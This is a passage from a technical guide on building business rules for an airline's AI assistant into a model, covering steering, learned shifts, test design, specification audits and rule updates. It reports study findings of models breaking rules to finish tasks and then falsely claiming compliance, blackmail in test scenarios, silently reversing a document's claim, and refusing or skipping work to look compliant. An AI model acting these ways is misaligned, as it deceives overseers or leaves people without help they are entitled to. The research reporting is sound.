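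Lee and colleagues tested both on five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 harmless instructions to fit each category. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law". They computed each condition vector from 700 requests in its category and 3,500 from the other categories and the harmless originals. They could make a model refuse requests in one category, or in any of several categories joined with "or".

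Adding "not" to a condition could make the model refuse everything outside one category, including four kinds of request absent from the training examples, such as gambling and financial advice. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is less similar in meaning to the other categories. The airline's conditions are much closer in meaning than any of these categories. A question about a second bag on a domestic flight differs from one about an international flight by a word or two, or only by a field in the booking.

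Rules can also interfere. When the researchers added refusals for some categories and removed the model's existing refusals for others, the new refusals generally became less effective. They remove a refusal by subtracting the vector they would otherwise add, so if a request meets both conditions at equal strength, the two pushes cancel:

$$h + \alpha v - \alpha v = h .$$

The model then behaves as it would have without either rule. The airline states that its refund limit takes priority over goodwill, but adding the vectors gives neither rule priority. The software would have to compare the detected conditions first and add only the vector for the higher-priority rule.

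### Building rules from detected elements

A rule such as "a gold member asks for a second bag" also requires checking that two conditions are both true. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) detects small elements of a conversation and uses ordinary code to apply the logic that combines them. Its 23 elements include making a threat, discussing tax and asking someone to send money. A rule against tax scams fires when a conversation contains both a threat and a discussion of tax.

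To build a detector, the researchers generate about 300 short examples of each element and ask the model to revise each example while thinking about that element. They record the attention outputs in the middle and later layers and train a small network on them to estimate which elements are present at each token. The operator can then write a new rule from existing elements without any more training. An element normally counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation.

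GAVEL tested its detector on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B. Each had 100 test conversations that broke the rule and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics, a form of near-miss test. GAVEL's false-positive rate averaged about 0.4%, compared with 7% for a classifier trained on whole categories of misuse and 60% for CAST's condition check used as a detector. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on harmful and on harmless conversations, was 96% for GAVEL and 59% for CAST. But the results vary with the set-up. In a separate comparison of which activations to use, the same kind of detector wrongly flagged 14% of harmless conversations about online shopping.

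Reading activations adds less than 1% to the running time. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin with English examples, which would suit an airline. GPT-4 as a judge matched GAVEL on plain conversations. When harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, GPT-4's detection rate fell to between 12% and 15% in two categories, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. A rule that fires can stop the reply, replace it or trigger steering, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection, not how well steering would then work.

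Joining elements with "and" doesn't capture the relations between them. For example, a refund request contains the same two elements whether the customer writes "you cancelled my flight" or "I cancelled my flight". To distinguish the two, the airline would need a separate element for cancellation by the airline, and the booking system would still be a better source for finding out who cancelled.

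### False triggers with 200 detectors

Suppose each of the airline's 200 rules has its own detector, each detector fires wrongly on 1% of messages, and the errors are independent. For a message that meets none of the conditions, the chance of at least one false trigger is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87 .$$

On average, two detectors fire. For a typical message, to which 12 rules do apply, the other 188 still produce a false trigger 85% of the time. To keep the figure for 200 detectors to 5%, the error rate $q$ of each one must satisfy

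$$1-(1-q)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.95^{1/200} \approx 0.00026 ,$$

or about one error in 3,900 messages. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take some 11,700 messages without a single false trigger. Lee and colleagues used 500 harmless requests in their test.

GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% of everyday conversations from one collection and 0.8% from another. If those figures cover alarms from any of the nine rules, as seems likely, the rates per rule are about 1% and 0.09%. Even the lower rate is more than three times what the airline would need.

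A stricter threshold reduces false triggers but misses more of the rules that apply. If each detector caught 85% of the cases it should, about the most that the Hermes 2 Pro results allow, and errors were independent, the detectors would find all 12 applicable rules for only 14% of messages. In practice, errors cluster because detectors for 30 refund rules respond to similar wording. Fewer messages would therefore have a false trigger, but those messages would receive several wrong vectors at once.

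Some newer methods vary the strength of the push instead of switching it on or off. The method in *GAPS* (2026) scales the push by a trained detector's output and selects which individual numbers in the activations to change. This can weaken the effect of a false trigger. A simpler way to limit false triggers is to use fewer detectors. With three detectors for the tone rule, each triggering falsely on 1% of messages, about 3% of messages would have a false trigger.

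The airline could also use the detectors to choose which rule text to load. Two false triggers would then add about 120 tokens to the prompt instead of distorting the reply. This is untested, but it could help when customers describe a delay without using the word "delay".

### What steering does to attention

A false trigger can do more than change the tone. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, examined steering that adds a vector $r$ to the attention queries. With strength $\lambda$, this changes the score of an earlier token with key $k_j$ by

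$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

If $\delta_j$ were the same for every token, the proportions would not change and steering would have no effect. Steering works by changing which tokens the model attends to, which can draw attention away from the facts. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering often shifted attention from these to less important ones. In one example, a steered model wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although it did. An airline assistant could overlook a bag's weight in the same way.

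The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, averaged over several kinds of steering unrelated to maths.

| Method | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.2% |
| Steering the queries | 22.5% |
| CAST | 41.8% |
| Steering the queries, with correction | 66.6% |

CAST leaves the model unchanged when its condition doesn't hold, so the condition must have fired on at least a third of these unrelated problems.

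For the correction in the last row, Luo and colleagues compare the keys of tokens that normally get a lot of attention with the keys of tokens that get little. They then remove the parts of the steering vector that would shift attention between the two groups, but only in the 20% of attention units most prone to this problem. The correction keeps over 95% of the steering effect, but the researchers have not extended it to methods such as CAST that steer the model's main activations.

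The damage gets worse as the text gets longer. In another test, they steered the model to put its whole reply in quotation marks while it looked up facts in a long text. With 16,000 tokens of text, the model found 97.8% of the facts without steering, 72.6% with ordinary steering and 88.2% with the correction. As the text grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, the share of replies in quotation marks fell from 88.5% to 36.4% with ordinary steering and from 84.6% to 71.6% with the correction. The airline's full prompt is 12,000 tokens long, so steering the tone while keeping the other rules in the prompt could make the assistant worse at reading those rules.

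### Latent Harness: training a shift from an instruction

A fixed vector pushes in the same direction whatever the model is processing. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, train a shift that depends on the current activations. After each layer, the software computes

$$h' = h + s\,\alpha\, U\varphi(Dh) ,$$

where $D$ reduces the activations to eight numbers, $\varphi$ is a simple function, $U$ expands the result to full size, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $s$ is a strength the operator can change at any time. The matrices contain 0.03% to 0.04% as many numbers as the model. The researchers train them by context distillation from a written instruction, but leave the model's own weights frozen.

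The experiment used seven instructions of at most 60 tokens, about the length of one airline rule. One was to break a problem into numbered steps, and another was to answer concisely. Of 49 combinations of instruction, model and task, the comparison included only the ten in which the written instruction clearly helped. In eight of the ten, the shift kept at least half of the benefit, and in six of those eight it did better than the written instruction.

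| Model, task and instruction | No instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Learned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short programs, numbered steps | 4.2% | 41.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, science questions, be concise | 24.0% | 38.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes-or-no questions, be concise | 69.7% | 80.9% | 77.4% |

The large gain in the first row is weak evidence of rule-following, because the model rarely produced code in a usable format without help, and a shift trained directly on correct programs reached 56.2%. The number of numbered steps is better evidence. The model wrote an average of 4.5 with the instruction and 4.6 with the shift, but none without either. The shift also reproduced the effects of bad instructions. Telling a model to verify its answers lowered its maths score by 10.7 points, and the shift trained from that instruction lowered it by 6.7.

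Only one pair of shifts was tested together, one for numbered steps and one for writing out calculations first. Applying both raised the programming score by 62.4 points, while putting both texts in the prompt raised it by only 8.8. Shifts that were too strong again caused failures. On a test of tool use, results were stable at strengths from 0.35 to 0.70, but at higher strengths the share of runs with a valid answer eventually fell from 100% to 28%.

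None of the seven instructions has a condition like those in the airline's rules. Li and colleagues also trained shifts on successful runs by software agents, but they tested whether the agents completed their tasks, not whether they obeyed business rules.

### What a vector can express

Steering works best for general behaviors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, so they trained steering methods that adjust their strength for each token. When the text was equally coherent, their best method scored higher than prompting on three personality traits, including flattery. The difference was slight for two Llama models and large for Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 versus 71.6).

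Formatting instructions were harder to enforce by steering. With Gemma 2 9B, the best steering method followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for prompting alone and 93.1% for prompting and steering together. Five of the 12 types of instruction need a value, such as the number of sections to include, and a single steering vector has no parameter for it. Increasing the vector's strength pushes the model further in the same direction, but doesn't change two sections to three or a €300 limit to €400.

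It is also hard to keep many requirements separate. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested steering for 21 organisational values, such as integrity and innovation. The table shows how often models complied with every value relevant to a workplace scenario. The prompt listed only those values.

| Model | Neither | Steering only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
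| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 66.1% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 66.2% | 60.5% | 72.6% |

For Qwen and Mistral, the gain from adding steering to the prompt could be due to chance. The usual way of building steering vectors produced nearly the same vector for every value, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 on Qwen. In effect, each vector pushed the model towards compliance in general. Mittal and colleagues made the vectors more distinct by comparing answers written with and without one value in the prompt, but this didn't let them control each value separately. When they steered towards a single value, compliance with it fell on average in two of the three models. In the third, compliance with that value rose, but compliance with the other values changed by more than twice as much.

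Steering hasn't helped models apply detailed rules either. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested it on judgements about regulatory compliance, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and no setting significantly beat the unsteered model at either size. None of these experiments shows that a vector can encode a fee table or an exception inside another condition. To quote €40 for the gold member's 26 kg bag, the assistant has to look up facts and compare numbers, and steering it towards "baggage rules" doesn't supply the 23 kg limit or the price.

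If the airline runs an open-weight model, it could try steering to enforce the ban on jokes when a detector identifies a delay, cancellation or lost property. Steering is less suitable for the acknowledgement, which belongs only in the first sentence. Applying the steering vector to the whole reply might make the assistant apologise throughout, so the software would have to remove the vector after the first sentence, and not apply it at all if an earlier reply already contained an acknowledgement.

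## Testing whether the rules were installed

Suppose the airline has trained an adapter for its tone rule, put the refund limit in a guard and moved the other rules into a store. If the whole system follows 97% of applicable rules, the airline still can't tell from that figure which parts work, or how often the model would have behaved correctly with no rules. The procedure below can be used to find out both for any method because it requires only a record of what the system writes and does.

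### Four runs of the same messages

The airline sends one set of messages through four set-ups:

1. the original model without the rules
2. the original model with all 200 rules in its prompt (the prompted baseline)
3. the new system without the rule text
4. the new system with all 200 rules in its prompt as well

The new system includes everything that will run in production. If a search loads 25 rules for each reply, those rules stay in the third run, which leaves out only the full text. The table shows invented results for four rules.

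| Rule | Original, no rules | Prompted baseline | New system | New system with text | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclamation marks | 60% | 99% | 98% | 99% | The rule is installed |
| No jokes | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% | The messages are too easy to tell |
| €40 for a gold member's heavy second bag | 0% | 95% | 5% | 94% | The rule is missing, but the model can still read it |
| Refund limit | 30% | 97% | 96% | 80% | The rule is installed, but the text interferes |

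The original model rarely jokes with upset customers, so its 98% isn't evidence of the adapter's effect. Messages from customers who joke about their own delays would be a better test. The last row resembles the TriMPI result, where putting the policy back in a trained model's prompt lowered its scores.

Because every run uses the same messages, the airline can compare the results message by message. Suppose the baseline and the new system differ on 42 of 1,000 messages, with the baseline right on 30 and the new system right on 12. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

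### Six kinds of test for each rule

| Test | Example for the refund limit | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Please refund the €180 I paid for my seat." | Refund €180 |
| Near miss | "Has the €180 refund for my seat arrived?" | Look it up, and pay nothing |
| Exception | "You cancelled my flight. I want my €450 fare back." | Refund €450 if the records confirm it |
| Unfamiliar wording | "The board went red and we all got sent home. My 450 euros, please." | The same |
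| Late turn | The €450 request after 15 turns about baggage | The same |
| Combination | A gold member demands €500 and asks about a 26 kg second bag | Pass the claim to a human agent and quote €40 |

The assistant passes only if it gets both the trigger and its near miss right. Tests at €300 and €301 check the limit itself.

Including customers who argue can reveal failures that direct requests miss. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a method for measuring compliance with any written policy, tests each rule with a direct request, a longer scenario, a borderline case and a request that pushes the model to break the rule. GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 points lower under pressure than on direct requests, while two Claude models scored about the same on both.

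The people who write the tests should not see the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on similar scenarios had made the test less able to reveal the problem.

Testing only first replies can also understate how often a model fails. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6% of checks on the opening turn and 42.6% when the conversation continued. Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate rose from 30.7% to 55.4%.

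### Choosing combinations

Testing all 19,900 pairs of rules 300 times each would take almost 6 million tests, before considering groups of three.

Some tests should combine rules, because models make more errors when a request involves several at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.6% of 1,000 requests to deployed chatbots involved more than one policy, and that models were about three times as likely to get these wrong. The researchers then wrote 900 requests for chatbots at 30 invented companies, each involving at least two rules, and also tested the same rules one at a time. Five models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule tests and 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones. The combined requests involved about 2.6 rules each, so if errors on different rules were independent, the combined error rate would be at most about 10%. The researchers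 chose combinations likely to cause errors, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer.

Their method for selecting rule combinations would suit the airline. They kept a combination only if one plausible request could trigger all its rules and the rules called for different handling, as when one permits an answer and another requires a check first. Each company had about 29 rules, or more than 400 possible pairs, but only about eight combinations per company met both conditions. Seven of nine models had the most trouble with rules that required a check first.

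Before running a combined test, someone should write down what the reply must provide and what it must avoid. For the gold member in the table, the reply must provide the €40 fee and a transfer to a human agent, and it must not promise €500. The grader then doesn't have to work out how the rules fit together.

### Reciting a rule and applying it

A model can break a rule it has been given. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that lacked a signature. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document and in 4.7% when the user stated it. Adding instructions and reminders to keep working until the task was done raised these rates to 43.6% and 8.5%.

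In 87 of 98 sampled violations of document rules, the model had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. An airline's assistant could likewise look up a rule and still break it. However, the comparison with the user's version of the rule isn't perfect, because that version also named the items the rule covered.

The airline should therefore test separately whether the assistant can state the weight limit on a free second bag, work out whether a particular customer would have to pay, and book the bag. Liu and colleagues found that training on more worked cases can improve a model's ability to act on rules while damaging its ability to recite them. Reciting the rules is still a useful early signal. Among models that Kutasov's team trained on documents about Claude's constitution, those that recalled it better also tended to behave better.

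The assistant's own account is poor evidence that it followed the rules. In 60 of 178 violations examined in *Unfinished-Bench*, the model's final report falsely stated that it had complied. The airline should check the payment record instead.

### How many tests are enough

If a rule fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

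$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a rule passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. Testing all 200 rules this thoroughly takes 60,000 tests.

The 60,000 tests measure only how often the model fails to follow a rule that applies. Setting an equally tight limit on how often it follows a rule that doesn't apply would take another 60,000 tests, using cases that fall just outside each rule. The 95% confidence also holds only for each rule separately. If all 200 rules failed 1% of the time, about ten would still pass 300 tests without a failure. To be 95% confident in all 200 limits at once, the airline would need about 825 tests per rule, or 165,000 in all.

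The tests also have to be independent, and 300 paraphrases of one request are not. Suppose the airline writes ten situations and 30 versions of each, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 tests then carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{300}{1 + (30-1) \times 0.5} \approx 19$$

independent ones, and passing them all shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 15%.

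Running the model costs little compared with the human work. At the prices assumed earlier, the input for 60,000 requests with the cached rule set costs $72. Grading the replies at one minute each would take a person 1,000 hours. One message can test several common rules, but somebody still has to write messages for the rare ones.

Detecting small differences between systems also takes many tests. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), 40% of 2,304 runs contained a violation. The four best models had violation rates of 22% to 24%, and three repeats of each task were too few to distinguish them.

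### Spending a smaller budget

The expected daily loss from rule $i$ is

$$L_i = f_i \, p_i \, c_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is how often the rule applies each day, $p_i$ its failure rate and $c_i$ the cost of one failure. The airline doesn't know $p_i$ before testing, so it can rank the rules by $f_i c_i$. For refunds, 5,000 requests a day at an average loss of €100 give €500,000. If the assistant quotes 3,000 baggage fees a day and an error costs €30, baggage comes to €90,000. Rules about safety or legal duties belong at the top even if they seldom apply, because an average understates a rare disaster.

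With 10,000 tests, the airline might divide the rules like this:

| Group | Rules | Tests per rule | Total | Highest plausible failure rate if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious | 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 1% |
| Common or nested | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3% |
| The rest | 150 | 20 | 3,000 | 14% |

Twenty tests will almost certainly reveal a missing rule, though they can't show that a rule is reliable. A rule that fails half the time would pass all 20 about one time in a million. If a rule in the bottom group fails even once, the airline can test it further.

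### Grading the replies

Programs should again grade whatever they can. Where the airline needs a judge model, it should check the verdicts against human labels. *CompliBench* (2026) found that judges penalised replies that followed the rules and missed real violations, mostly because they misjudged when a rule applied. In the tests with ten simultaneous rules, a judge also greatly overstated compliance.

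The wording of a rule can mislead a judge too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against a rule from OpenAI's specification about preventing imminent harm. The rule also limited models to generic advice, so the judges failed replies that explained how to perform CPR.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI prepares a judge. For each test, the researchers write a short note on what counts as compliance. People label sample replies as compliant or not, and the researchers investigate wherever the judge disagrees with those labels. In the test itself, the judge scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass.

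The human labels also let the airline correct its estimate. If the judge catches a share $d$ of real violations, wrongly flags a share $f$ of good replies and flags a share $o$ of all replies, the true violation rate is about

$$v = \frac{o-f}{d-f} .$$

If a judge catches 80% of violations, wrongly flags 5% of good replies and flags 8% of all replies, the true violation rate is 4%. Such a judge is too inaccurate to confirm that the rate is within a 1% limit, so people should review the replies it flags and a sample of those it passes.

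Results should list each rule's success rate, lowest first. If 199 rules succeed 99.5% of the time and the refund-limit rule always fails, the average over all 200 rules is still 99.0%.

### Audits of published specifications

AI developers face the same problem with their own rule sets, and several audits have measured the results. In the most detailed, Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. A panel of three models selected rules that an AI could obey or break in a single reply, and 397 of these were tested with four requests each. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the replies.

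GPT-4o broke the strictest rules in OpenAI's specification, those worded with "must" or similar, in 58 of 160 tests (36%). It broke 71% of those rules at least once, so the failure rate depends heavily on whether an audit counts tests or rules. On a smaller set of requests, the violation rate was 32% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for GPT-4o. On the strictest rules in Claude's constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model failed 3 of 87.

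Every model scored higher on Claude's constitution, including Llama 3.1 8B, which neither company made, so these figures don't show that Anthropic trained its models better. After Rhodes and Singer adjusted for the difference in difficulty between the two documents, none of the three models followed its own developer's document clearly better than the other company's. The unrelated models are a rough substitute for the run without rules, but the two documents may require much of the same behaviour, so training on either could help with both.

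The measured violation rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of the replies, three judges put GPT-4o's violation rate on the strictest rules at 22.5%, 35% and 42.5%, though across the whole audit they largely agreed on which models did better. The extracted rules had also often lost their qualifications, which inflates the violation count.

OpenAI's own audit used 596 everyday requests covering 225 clauses of its specification. Guo and Wolfe report compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. With fewer than three requests per clause on average, the audit measures overall compliance but can't establish whether a model follows any particular clause.

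Chan warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little, and that a low score may reflect a difficult rule rather than a lack of effort. The airline can avoid some of this uncertainty because it knows its own traffic and the cost of each error.

### Lost abilities and needless refusals

Installing rules can damage abilities unrelated to the rules. The airline should give the original model and the new system the same unrelated tasks, such as translating a letter or adding up receipts, along with a standard test of general instruction-following. In the comparison with learned caches, a larger adapter weakened a model's general knowledge, which tests of the rules alone would not have revealed.

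An assistant can avoid breaking most prohibitions by refusing every request. Rhodes and Singer leave refusals out of their compliance score, but counting every refusal as a violation lowered the scores of three models by only 1.3 to 2.9 points. Lee and colleagues made a version of each office task in which the same action was allowed, to catch models that were too cautious. One model often used no work tools at all, so in some cases it appeared to comply only because it didn't do the task. The airline should likewise pair each forbidden action with a permitted one, such as a €280 refund that needs no approval, and count how many permitted requests the assistant completes.

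| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The new system does no better than the original model, though the prompt helps | The rule was never installed, or had too few training examples |
| It passes triggers but fails near misses | It learned a keyword instead of the condition |
| It fails only on unfamiliar wording | The training requests were too similar to each other |
| It follows each rule alone but not together | Training lacked combinations, or the priority is missing |
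| It recites the rule but doesn't apply it | Training had documents but too few worked cases |
| It applies the rule but can't explain it | Training had only worked cases |
| It fails late in conversations | Training used single messages, or the software dropped the rule |
| It does worse with the rule text in its prompt | Training never included the text |
| Violations fall and refusals rise | The grader rewarded refusals, or a guard is too broad |
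| Unrelated tasks get worse | The adapter is too large, training went on too long, or steering is too strong |

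## Changing the rules after they are installed

Suppose the airline raises its refund limit from €300 to €400. If the rule is stored as text, someone changes one number. If the airline has trained the rule into the model's weights, there is no line to edit, and a correction in the prompt has to override behaviour learned from thousands of training cases. Rule changes are therefore the hardest case for internalisation, and the airline changes its baggage prices several times a year.

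### When the prompt contradicts the training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on an artificial policy with conditions nested three deep, then tested two kinds of change to that policy. For a full replacement, the prompt contained a complete policy the model had never seen. For a partial change, the prompt named the trained policy by its identifier and listed only the parts that differed. The table gives success rates for the model trained with their full method.

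| Solved cases in training | Original policy, not in the prompt | Partial change in the prompt | New policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 27% | 12% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 17% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 41% | 22% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 47% | 25% | 5% |

The prompted baseline scored 53%. After training, the model could hardly use a new policy, even with every rule in its prompt. Models trained only on solved cases did worse, scoring 0% to 2% on new policies and 0% on partial changes.

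With more training, the model's success on partial changes rose from 9% to 25%, probably because it learned the unchanged parts better, not because it got better at accepting corrections. Its success on the original policy rose too, and at every training size it handled the changed policy about half as often as the original.

The model probably failed on new policies because its training prompts contained an identifier and no rules, so it learned to answer without reading rules. Training hardly changed its score on a general test of instruction-following, so such a test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Training on more solved cases also made the model less able to explain the policy it had learned.

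Wang and colleagues got much better results with TriMPI, their three-stage method. For the picture rules, they put a new decision tree in the prompt under the old policy's name. For the tool rules, they changed some conditions, such as how much credit a user needs for a particular version of a text-recognition tool, which is similar to changing a refund limit.

| Model and policy | Picture rules in text | Picture rules with images | Tool rules |
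|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, changed policy in the prompt | 13.2% | 6.6% | 19.4% |
| Solved cases with reasoning, changed policy in the prompt | 16.4% | 25.2% | 38.7% |
| Full method, changed policy in the prompt | 48.7% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Full method, original policy, not in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 81.1% |

Here training made the model better at following a policy it had not trained on. Three differences could explain this, though nobody has tested them separately. TriMPI shows the model the policy text in its first and last stages. The picture training covered ten policies at once, which favours learning how to follow a decision tree over memorising one. The untrained 7-billion-weight model was also so poor at using a policy in its prompt that training could not make it much worse.

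Even with TriMPI, the score on the tool rules was 18 points lower after the change. The airline couldn't accept that for payments.

### Wording a temporary correction

The airline may still need a correction in the prompt while it trains a new version. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned. The tuned models were much more likely to reject a terse contradiction, but the difference nearly vanished when the prompt contained a coherent passage. A correction such as "The limit is now €400" may therefore be too short. The airline should write out the whole rule with its exception and priority, give the date and reason for the change, and state that it replaces the €300 limit. The experiment concerned facts rather than rules, so the airline should test both the short and the full wording.

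A correction can also fail without any visible sign. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o was told to report what a document said without correcting it, but reversed the document's claim without saying so. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a possible internal cause. In three models, fine-tuning more than halved the early effect of a norm stated in the prompt, though this was measured in the models' internal scores, not in their answers. Generated adapters also often fail to override what the base model has already learned.

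When the old rule is in the prompt, staff should replace it instead of adding a correction below it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes tests in which the end of a prompt cancels instructions given at the start. It suggests that models may have difficulty with this because instructions in training data are usually clear and given only once.

### Editing or retraining a single rule

Model editing tries to change one thing a model has learned by altering its weights directly. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes methods that locate the middle-layer weights most responsible for a fact and apply a small update to them. Later methods change thousands of facts by spreading small updates over several layers. According to the survey, such changes can distort or overwrite other knowledge. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language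 Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts. In one experiment, an AI editor received 16 worked maths solutions and had to alter a small model so that it would reason without a prompt telling it to. These methods are unproven for the refund rule, which has a limit, an exception and a priority, unlike a single fact or a general habit.

The alternative is to train the existing model a little more each time a rule changes. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the model before training on the next one. After the last fact, they asked the model about the first 19.

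| How they taught every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's replies | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own replies | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

How well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers taught it later ones. After they taught it ten more facts with varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact correctly. When they taught the ten by repetition, it answered only 8% to 9% correctly, however carefully they had taught the original. Teaching the model a new refund limit by repetition could therefore damage its memory of a baggage rule that the airline had taught it thoroughly. In a different set-up, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that a model kept 31% of its recall of a first set of 500 facts after learning three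 more sets.

A model can retain traces of a fact it seems to have forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact. Training had made a sentence stating that fact more probable, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. The later facts were not updates to the earlier ones, so this doesn't directly test a changed rule. But it suggests that the €300 limit could remain in the weights after the assistant stops mentioning it, and perhaps reappear in an unusual conversation.

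Mixing old examples into the new training can help. Bei and colleagues did this when they added sets of policies one after another to their guard, and its detection scores on the four earlier sets fell by only 1.6% on average. For the assistant itself, it is safer to start again from the original model and train it on the complete, revised set of cases, because the new version will then have no earlier training on the €300 limit.

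### The work behind one change

The table compares what the airline would have to do to change the limit under each method. The times for generated adapters and caches come from the experiments described earlier, and the others are rough estimates.

| Where the limit is | What staff change | Time before testing | What they must retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | A number and a message in the code | Minutes | The refund limit |
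| Prompt or store | The rule, its examples and any copies | Minutes | Refund rules, and whether the search still finds them |
| Generated adapter | The source text, then rerun the hypernetwork | Under a second to generate | Every rule in the adapter |
| Learned token or cache | The source text and practice replies, then retrain | About half an hour of training for a small model | Every rule it replaces |
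| Adapter or weights trained on cases | The cases and their reasoning, then retrain | Hours to days | Every trained rule and unrelated abilities |
| Weights trained on documents | The documents and cases, then repeat both stages | Days or longer | The same |

Steering is missing from the table because a vector can't hold an amount.

Correcting the training cases requires checking their reasoning as well as their outcomes. A €180 claim has the same outcome under both limits, but its reasoning may still cite €300. A search for the number will miss a case that says "three hundred euros" or splits a €350 claim between the assistant and a human agent.

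For the methods that change the model, testing is likely to take longer than producing the new version. A new adapter could break any rule it contains, so the airline would have to repeat most of its 10,000 tests. If people had to grade a fifth of the replies at one minute each, the grading would take about 33 hours. In contrast, a program can check the guard at dozens of amounts in seconds.

### Releasing the new limit

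The airline keeps its refund limit in the guard and as text, and uses an adapter only for tone. It can change the limit in six steps.

1. **Record the change.** The new rule set gets its own identifier, #A200-2, and the old one stays unchanged as #A200-1. *Agent Gym* (2026), a system for correcting deployed assistants, records who approved each rule, when, for which cases, and which section of the rule book it belongs to. It also checks for conflicts with existing rules. The airline should add the date the rule takes effect, and whether that means the date of the claim or of the payment.

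2. **Find every copy.** Old versions do real damage when they pile up. In the simulated airline that Devanathan and colleagues built, assistants working from the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones. For assistants with rewritten notes, the gap was 3 to 7 points. Even when an assistant had every rule it needed, its success rate fell from about 70% to about a third once it held six or more outdated versions.

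3. **Test changed and unchanged behaviour separately.** *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) does this with 500 facts that changed on Wikipedia and a set of facts that stayed the same. For the airline, only claims above €300 and up to €400 without a cancellation or approval should have a new outcome, so it needs tests at €301, €350, €400 and €401. Claims of €180 or €500 should come out as before. The tone adapter needs these tests as well, because the old refund rule was in the prompt during its training. The tests should also run under the same limits as the live system. Two of the models that updated assistants for Devanathan and colleagues left a new cap on prompt size out of their tests, and their assistants then failed because of it.

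4. **Set a floor for each group of rules.** Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, describe how a bank maintains an assistant that audits mortgage documents. Each proposed revision is a readable edit, with a link from the procedure to the policy clause behind it. The system accepts a revision only if, for every category $c$ of cases,

$$p_c^{\text{new}} \ge (1-\epsilon)\,p_c^{\text{start}},$$

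where $p_c$ is the success rate and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. A gain in one category can't hide a loss in another. The starting rate stays fixed while the system tries successive revisions. If the airline compared each version only with the one before and allowed a 2% loss each time, ten changes could reduce a success rate of 98% to 80%. Shu and colleagues also keep the cases that earlier revisions fixed and recheck a sample of them.

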